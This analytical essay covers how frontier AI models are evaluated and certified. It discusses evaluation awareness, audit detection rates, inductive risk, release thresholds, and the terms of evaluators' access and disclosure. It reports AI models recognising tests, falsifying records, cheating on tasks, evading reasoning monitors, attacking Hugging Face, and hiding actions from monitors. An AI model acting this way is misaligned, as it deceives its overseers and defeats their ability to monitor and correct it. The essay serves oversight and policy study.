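Written reasoning is an unreliable guide to awareness because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In one o3 test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the experimental training run and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

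Evaluators with access to a model's internal states can look for activity associated with being tested, weaken it, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. But the method may not remove all of the awareness. Ivanov quotes a system card for a model that showed very high rates of unspoken awareness in a blackmail test. Weakening the associated activity reduced those rates substantially, but they remained fairly high. The change may also affect the model's behaviour in other ways, so evaluators need to compare the result with the effect of random changes of similar strength.

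### Comparing tests with deployment records

OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Such comparisons can expose a misleading test, which evaluators can then correct before using it on the next model. Like other monitoring, though, the comparisons come too late for a model's first release, and records of real use contain few examples of rare dangers. Models also sometimes suspect that they are being tested during real use.

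### Estimating how much an audit would catch

Redwood Research suggests measuring the abilities a model would need to deceive its auditors, such as noticing a test and concealing its reasoning. A clean audit deserves more trust if the model lacks those abilities. However, a model that could hold back on the audit might also hold back on these measurements.

Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden flaw and see whether auditors find it. Redwood mentions a recent exercise of this kind in which the auditors failed. Repeating it with many models would let reviewers estimate the detection rate. If auditors found the flaw in seven of ten models, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 89%. If reviewers initially thought there was a 20% chance that a model was dangerous, a clean audit would lower that to between 3% and 13%. Flaws that researchers plant may also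 be easier or harder to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

### Whether current models are scheming

OpenAI's Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them, according to NPR. How developers have reported their tests for long-term scheming is disputed, but Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current AIs are not gaming their tasks for any very long-term goal beyond the task at hand.

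Mallen's view fits most of the evidence about cheating and awareness. GPT-5.6 Sol made METR's measurement unreliable by cheating on individual tasks, which does not require a long-term plan. If he is right, the share of dangerous models that hold back on every test would be lower than the 30% in the invented example. A model that games one task at a time has no lasting reason to hide an ability, so evaluators who vary the tasks and incentives have a better chance of finding it. His claim is about current models, and developers would need new evidence before relying on it for later ones.

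## Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and who should decide

A test that catches 70% of dangerous models can leave a cleared model with a 7% chance of being dangerous. An official then has to decide whether 7% is low enough. Better tests might lower the figure, but no test can determine what figure to accept. The acceptable figure depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do, what people would lose by doing without a safe one, and how much weight the official gives to each.

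### Questions that testing cannot settle

The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, used the word "trans-scientific" for questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". One of his examples was low-dose radiation. If mutations in mice increase in proportion to the X-ray dose, 150 millirems (roughly the yearly dose regulators then accepted for people) would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Confirming that directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, or 195 million at 60%.

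Weinberg saw two obstacles besides cost. He thought science could not predict what a particular person will do, because people vary too much, and could not settle questions about what is valuable. AI evaluators face all three obstacles. Three million runs of Zero Energy would cost too much, nobody can predict which customer will turn to crime, and no amount of testing can show whether a 7% chance of danger is acceptable.

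Engineers in Weinberg's day estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in 10 million per reactor per year. They listed the ways a reactor could fail and combined the known failure rates of its parts. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could prove that the list was complete, and checking them directly would require running roughly 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. A safety case for an AI model has the same weakness when its writers assume they have thought of every route to harm.

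A letter in the same journal as Weinberg's article, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for certification because research may improve the tests but will not remove the need to choose an acceptable level of risk.

Engineers can sometimes make that choice easier. By 1972 they could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation the original standards allowed, which according to Weinberg resolved the controversy over the standards. Similarly, an AI developer could build a safeguard so effective that both cautious and relaxed officials would accept the remaining risk.

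### Drawing the line between science and policy

Weinberg wanted scientists to make clear where their science ends, but he saw how reluctant they were. In a bitter public dispute over low-level radiation, neither side would admit that the question was unresolvable.

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) coined the term "boundary-work" for the ways scientists describe science to include some activities and exclude others. He found that their descriptions changed depending on what they were competing with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed the practical usefulness of science when he compared it with religion, and its theoretical side when he compared it with engineering.

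Sheila Jasanoff, who studied how American regulators use science, applied the idea to policy in *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987). Scientists, agencies and industry disagreed about where science ended and policy began, and each had something to gain from the answer. Experts settle the questions that count as science, with little say for outsiders, while officials may settle those that count as policy even when the experts disagree. Jasanoff treats "trans-science" as one of the labels people use in these disputes.

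Many regulators leave risk assessment to scientists and risk management to politicians. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) calls the resulting appearance of value-free science a façade. Reasonable scientists can usually defend more than one method, so a party with money and connections can almost always find an expert who can make a respectable case for the answer it wants.

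UK AISI separates evaluating AI models from deciding whether to release them, and declines responsibility for the release decision. When a developer announces that a model "falls below the threshold", it makes the release decision sound like a measurement, although someone at the company chose the threshold, the tests and how much doubt to tolerate.

### Why calling a model safe is a value judgement

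Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot leave value judgments to other people. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

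Conventional statistics also requires a decision about how much risk of error to accept. A researcher who uses the 5% significance level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when none exists, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. By the same argument, an evaluator who calls a model safe has judged that the remaining chance of error is tolerable, given the consequences of being wrong.

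Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) places these judgements much earlier in the research, before anyone accepts or rejects a conclusion. Her main case is a 1978 study that regulators relied on heavily. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Over twelve years, pathologists examined the female rats' liver slides three times and got three different sets of counts. The last team, which worked at the request of the paper industry, had seven members, who voted on how to classify the slides they disagreed about.

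A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while one who calls them all malignant will make it look more dangerous, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. The usual remedy is to hide which rats received which dose, but this could not fully work here because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the third count.

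AI evaluators also have to judge borderline cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was more than 20 times as long when METR counted runs with cheating as successes instead of failures. An evaluator risks understating a danger by publishing only the lower figure, or raising a false alarm by publishing only the higher one. Someone has to decide how to report such runs before an official receives any result.

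### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch "safe" would serve one of them badly. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can decide according to what is at stake.

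A given chance that an AI model will produce harmful chemistry advice may be acceptable if its users are a few hundred vetted researchers but unacceptable if they are the general public, so a single verdict of "safe" would be wrong for the public.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 7% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 7%, which takes the same kind of judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his own view faced serious, perhaps fatal, difficulties, but did not think this made Rudner right.

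Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists can keep values out of their findings without having to state a probability. They can weaken a claim until hardly anyone could reasonably doubt it, by giving a range, repeating the analysis under each plausible assumption, reporting only that an outcome is possible, or admitting that they do not know. Betz cites guidance for report authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. Elected decision makers can then choose how much risk to take. Betz wants to keep values out of the findings mainly because he thinks a handful of experts should not set collective goals in a democracy.

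Douglas replies, in later work that Betz quotes, that an estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that a scientist who considers it accurate enough has judged the consequences of an error tolerable. Betz answers that a sufficiently cautious statement, such as "we have not been able to refute this", leaves no doubt worth worrying about. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* (John, 2015) argues that the panel's work does not escape value judgements. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (Steele, 2012) argues that in practice science advisers have to make them, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. For example, an evaluator who has to mark a model as above or below a threshold cannot answer that the result depends on how cheating is counted.

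Betz's advice still improves most evaluation reports. METR published its results under both scoring rules, so readers could see how much depended on the choice. But a cautious statement such as "We cannot exclude that this model is dangerous" is true of almost every capable model, so it does little to help an official choose between them. Evaluators also make hundreds of small choices about prompts, tasks and graders, and nobody can rerun the analysis for each. They have to decide which ones matter enough to report, and that decision depends partly on the consequences of error. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state the values involved as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policy packages that serve different goals. For an AI evaluation, that could mean one set of results and a separate recommendation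 for each attitude to risk.

### Weighing a false clearance against a false refusal

Jeffrey describes a standard way to combine probabilities with values, which is to pick the option with the best expected outcome. Suppose an official must clear or refuse a system. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, C the harm from a false clearance (releasing a dangerous system), and R the loss from a false refusal (holding back a safe one).

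- Clearing the system has an expected cost of p × C.
- Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R.
- Clearing is better when pC < (1 − p)R, which rearranges to p < R/(R + C).

The official only needs to judge how many times worse a false clearance is than a false refusal, without putting a value on either. If a false clearance is ten times as bad, the limit on the chance of danger is 1/11, or about 9%, so the official clears a system with a 7% chance of danger. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.1%, and the official refuses the same system. The decision changes at a ratio of about 13 to 1. Two officials who judge this ratio differently can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the release.

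The rule also shows how good a test must be before a clean result can justify release. Like the calculation that gave 7%, the last column assumes a 20% chance of danger before the test and no false alarms.

| Cost of a false clearance relative to a false refusal | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Decision at 7% | Share of dangerous models the test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Clear | None, since 20% is already acceptable |
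| 10 times | 9% | Clear | More than 60% |
| 100 times | 1% | Refuse | More than 96% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | Refuse | More than 99.6% |

An official who considers approving an unsafe system 1,000 times as bad as refusing a safe one would refuse the system regardless of the result of a test with a 70% detection rate, so commissioning that test alone would waste money. Officials who settle this ratio first can check whether a proposed evaluation could change their decision.

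Evaluators can rarely narrow the probability to a single figure such as 7%. In the planted-flaw example, it could be anywhere from 3% to 13% after the clean audit, so an official with a 9% limit would clear the system at 3% but refuse it at 13%. Douglas's point matters here because an evaluator who reports only the middle of the range has in effect made the decision for the official.

Some statisticians think that in many cases nobody can justify any probability. Jeffrey discusses an alternative, the minimax rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. A certifier following this rule would refuse every system that would be worse to clear wrongly than to refuse wrongly, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey called the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism, though he accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right and regretted that nobody had explained when.

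Officials usually have options besides full release and refusal. Suppose an official considers releasing a dangerous system 50 times as bad as refusing a safe one, and the system has a 7% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that releasing it only to vetted customers would sacrifice 30% of its benefits but prevent 90% of the harm. If R is the loss from refusing a safe system, the expected loss is 3.5R for full release, 0.93R for refusal and about 0.63R for restricted release. Restricted release is best, provided that the developer can keep other people out. If a customer leaked the model's weights, most of the 90% reduction in harm would be lost.

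### Whose costs count

The acceptable risk under this rule depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose holding back a safe model would cost its developer $100 million in profit and its customers $100 million in lost benefits. Releasing a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $500 million. If the developer counted only its own losses, it would release the model if the chance that it was dangerous was below about 17%. If it counted everyone's losses, the limit would be about 2%. At a 7% chance of danger, a self-interested developer would therefore release a model that the public should want it to hold back.

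This is the main argument against leaving the decision to developers, and it holds even if they are honest and careful. Developers know their systems better than anyone else, which is a good reason to rely on their evidence but gives them no special claim to decide how much risk other people should bear. Making developers pay for more of the damage would bring the two limits closer together, although no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

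Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public may blame them for a disaster they allowed but never notice the benefits of a model they refused. An official who wants credit for attracting AI companies has the opposite incentive. Weinberg favoured open debate, although it tends to exaggerate unlikely accidents. He thought public participation might deserve some of the credit for the American emphasis on safety. American reactors had containment shells to hold in radiation after an accident, while Soviet pressurised-water reactors had none until shortly before 1972.

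### What "cannot rule out" commits a developer to

Developers often act on a threshold before they know whether a model has crossed it. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex with the protections it requires for a "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI described this as a precaution in the model's system card and did not claim that the model had the capability. Under the rule, this can be sensible. If a false alarm leads only to some extra monitoring and a few annoyed customers, R is small, and even a low probability of danger justifies the precaution.

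"Cannot rule out" works in a similar way but doesn't specify how much doubt there is. A developer might be unable to rule out a capability that it considers 1% likely or 60% likely. The phrase is a useful trigger for protections if the developer has stated in advance what evidence would be enough to rule the capability out. Otherwise the developer can apply the phrase to one model and not to the next on similar evidence.

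After a model reaches a risk threshold, someone must still decide whether to release it, as OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework, and Reuters reported that it had paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Two days later the company began releasing the model, but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The threshold determined how strictly OpenAI had to protect the model, but OpenAI made a separate judgement of its own that those protections were good enough for release.

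A developer can also conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. This clearance carries more inductive risk than a precaution, because an error leaves the stricter protections off. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Yet Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because the threshold concerns new weapons and an attacker could do great harm with a known one. But a reader who sees only "threshold not crossed" could easily take it to mean that the model is no help with weapons.

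### The burden of proof

If the evidence is weak, the outcome may depend on who has to produce more of it. Some people want regulators to wait for proof of harm. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should add new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued more narrowly that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks it addresses.

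Their case is strongest when a rule is expensive and hard to undo. Such a rule makes R large, and if the feared harm never appears, nobody gets the money or the lost inventions back. It is also reasonable to compare a model with existing tools, since a model that only repeats what people could find with a search engine adds little danger.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring a high standard of evidence before acting favours doing nothing, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a record without accidents is weak evidence that rare accidents won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown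 nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for more evidence with very similarly worded statements by opponents of action on tobacco in 1965 and opponents of climate policy in 1990. They note that five of the 17 authors in Bommasani's group had industry ties that the original article did not disclose. Both points are good reasons to examine the argument for more evidence closely, but neither refutes it. People have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out to be small, though those cases are less famous.

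Casper and colleagues' most persuasive argument is that developers hold much of the evidence, so a government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may never get it. They therefore want regulation to start with rules that produce information, and list 15 goals for such rules. The cost-of-error rule supports this order. Requiring a developer to report its test results is a small burden and easy to repeal, so a small chance of serious danger is enough to justify it. Requiring approval before every release is a much larger burden and needs a stronger case. Bommasani's group could accept much of this, since it also called for evaluation, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them.

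The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harms. On that view, UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks can justify a rule before a real attack harms anyone. The complaint that the risks are hypothetical has weakened since the attack on Hugging Face and the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's tests in July 2026. Those incidents are evidence about agents that exceed their instructions, but they do little to show how likely mass casualties are.

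A stronger form of precaution reverses the burden of proof. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes the precautionary principle as requiring a technology's promoters to show that its benefits justify its spread. Applied strictly, this could block a useful model because its developer could not prove the absence of harm, much as the minimax rule would. European Union law takes a middle course. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that a requirement, such as a demand for more testing, must be suitable and necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Regulators have some discretion in complex cases, so the law leaves much of this judgment to them.

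### Roles for scientists who advise governments

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in their use. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions but does not recommend a policy. An issue advocate argues for a particular option, while an honest broker offers a range of options so that officials can choose according to their own values. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) uses the last two roles to study whether the evidence in public comments on American AI policy narrows or widens regulators' choices.

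Pielke's main worry is what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which a scientist presents a political preference as if the science required it. He has no objection to open advocacy. An evaluator who writes "the results show that the model is safe to release" may engage in stealth advocacy without meaning to, because the sentence depends on an unstated judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

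UK AISI mostly acts as what Pielke calls a science arbiter, since it reports what models did and leaves release decisions to others. Pielke thinks that role suits questions on which people share the same goals and the science is fairly certain. Neither condition holds for the release of a powerful AI model. Pielke's honest broker would compare the options of full release, restricted release, delay and refusal, estimating the harm and benefit of each and showing what relative weight on harm and benefit would favour it. UK AISI could write such a report, but in Britain the developer would still choose.

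## Agreeing the evaluators' access, time, pay and right to publish

Developers also largely control what outside evaluators can find out. NPR reports that no law requires a developer to admit third-party evaluators, so an evaluator has to negotiate with the developer. They agree which models and records the evaluator may use, how long it has, who pays, and what it may publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate the terms. Anyone who relies on the evaluator's report needs to know these terms, because each one limits what the evaluator could have found or said.

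### Which models and records the evaluators can use

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received both the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, along with the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR could test the model, but it knew only what OpenAI chose to share about the company's internal systems.

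METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but someone who distrusted OpenAI's figures would have less reason to accept it.

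METR could not check everything it considered important. It found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it, but warned that a successor that seemed better behaved might only have learned to evade the monitors. METR said that ordinary pre-release testing cannot determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

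Different claims therefore need different kinds of access.

| What the evaluators can use | What they can investigate |
|---|---|
| The released product | How well its safeguards hold up |
| The model without safeguards, and its reasoning | What the model can do |
| Versions saved during training, and the training data | Whether training rewarded unwanted behaviour |
| Records of internal use, and the monitoring system | Whether the model has misbehaved at work, and whether the developer would notice |
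| Conversations with staff | What the records leave out, and whether the company follows its own rules |

Even broad access is of limited use if evaluators lack time to examine the material. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The company had at first allowed two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

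They also could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. They could describe what the agents had done, but could not test whether that model would do the same in a slightly different situation. For future investigations, METR has since asked for complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data for similar incidents, and the ability to run every model involved, according to The Decoder.

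Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access. They worry that evaluators working inside the company could take its secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Evaluators can reduce that risk without narrowing what they may examine. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and shares details of unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to each model by a codename.

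### Four days to test GPT-6 Astra

Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" named after the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The standard includes a list of questions about test conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. If an evaluator publishes its answers, readers can see how far the conditions fell short of the standard.

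SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, published such a disclosure about GPT-6 Astra. According to NPR, OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days before the public release but gave it four, spread over six calendar days. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, but NPR does not report which parts it dropped. Those omissions determine what the remaining results can support. If SecureBio kept its automated questions but cut the work of human experts, it could still report how well Astra answers those questions, but it would have less evidence of how the model might help someone in a laboratory. By UK AISI's 2024 estimates, four business days are about enough for automated tests but too few for manual follow-up or full expert red-teaming.

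Lost time also makes a clean result less reassuring. Suppose that evaluators would detect a dangerous capability 70% of the time if they had 20 days, but 40% of the time if they had four. If a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, a clean result would lower that chance to 7% after the long test but only to 13% after the short one. An official who accepts a chance of at most 9% should clear the model after the long test and refuse it after the short one, even though the evaluators found nothing in either.

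Those detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for SecureBio's tests. An official who reads the disclosure knows to ask for more evidence, but a summary in a developer's system card might mention only the result.

Evaluators can still accept worse conditions than AEF-1 recommends. SecureBio could have refused them, but OpenAI could then have released Astra with less outside scrutiny of its biological capabilities. Other evaluators face the same choice. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the problem to get worse. A test that ends just before release also leaves the developer little time to fix any problems the evaluators find.

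### Who pays, and other ties to developers

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer. METR relies mainly on donations, and UK AISI is one of its funders. METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but developers do give it a lot of free use of their models.

According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship with AI companies". Free access is a normal part of outside testing. Fortune (2026) reports that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give free access to external evaluators of models that could pose systemic risks. But a developer can choose a different evaluator next time, and an evaluator that needs unreleased models for its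 research could then lose a great deal, even if it never charged a fee.

METR disclosed personal ties too. It works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against the potential for bias. Apollo Research described its own policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need enough expertise that they will probably have crossed paths professionally with people at the companies. A rule against all personal ties would therefore exclude many qualified evaluators.

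These ties give METR a motive to be lenient but do not show that it has been. METR has published at least one result unfavorable to OpenAI. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol stated that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company with employee-like access, in what NPR calls the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, so a damaging evaluation could hurt a product that Accenture helps to promote. The two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred to the press releases.

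American law restricts a similar conflict of interest in accounting. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a firm that audits a public company has been barred from selling that company many kinds of consulting. Accenture could reduce its conflict by separating its evaluation and consulting teams and keeping the evaluators' pay independent of sales. Outsiders would need to see those arrangements before giving the evaluators' conclusions full weight.

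### Who can edit or block the report

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

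OpenAI's terms have varied from one piece of work to the next.

| Work | What OpenAI could keep from the public | What the evaluators told readers, or may tell them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Conclusions that depended on non-public information | That OpenAI had this right, and that its review changed no conclusions |
| The Hugging Face investigation | Information it redacted from the report | That, except where noted, it redacted nothing more that was important to the conclusions |
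| The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring | All but a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Nothing about specific redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo Research's new assessment | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

The monitoring pilot tested how embedded evaluation could work at OpenAI. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research worked there from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Staff accompanied them, and the computers they used never left the building. They had access to internal code and documents, and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary in October.

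OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. So the pilot is good evidence that the system had flaws in July, but only weak evidence that OpenAI has removed them. Someone asked to certify the system would want the evaluators to repeat their attacks.

A developer's right to block reports can mislead readers even if every published report is honest. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators and lets the public see only a clean report. Each evaluator independently has a 70% chance of detecting a dangerous model. A dangerous model would get past a single evaluator 30% of the time, but it would get past at least one of the three about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). If the model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, a reader who saw a clean report and thought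 there had been only one test would put the chance at 7%, when it should be 14%.

To prevent this, developers could announce each evaluation before it begins, as medical researchers register trials. The public would then know that two reports were missing. Reports also need to indicate roughly what was redacted, because readers cannot otherwise allow for the missing evidence. Apollo's right to explain how each redaction affects its conclusions clearly improves on the terms of the monitoring pilot.

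### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

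| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training versions, training data, monitoring systems, some staff | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | One training run |
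| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, some staff | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training, to find and fix problems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will send a team of six for four months, and Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and cover how test results affect decisions to release models. OpenAI has made only a preliminary agreement with METR on a broader assessment of its monitoring, according to thezvi.

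Goodfire will mostly supply OpenAI with expertise, a role that thezvi compares to contract work and that differs from an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists both supplementing a developer's expertise and confirming its claims among the purposes of third-party assessments. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but a certifier should not count its involvement as independent confirmation that OpenAI's models are safe.

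#### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Many researchers complained that these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the staff's Slack messages. She said that staff help outside researchers find their blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

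Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. All three said publicly that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. They know how the company works, but they also have a personal grievance. *Mother Jones*, another critic, disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.

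OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims".

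The reply is a fair defence of a first trial, but it does not show that the access is like an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

How much the limits matter depends on the claim. Transluce can judge whether a set of tests is any good without reading Slack. The limits are a bigger problem for Apollo's claim that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use, because an employee outside the approved group might know of an attempt that is missing from the records. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and conversations with staff would be especially useful for checking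 this.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI explicitly addresses some of these problems. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

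None of the four assessors appears to have published findings under these agreements as of early December 2026.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditors' pay comes from a trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Gujarat required certain factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the customer.

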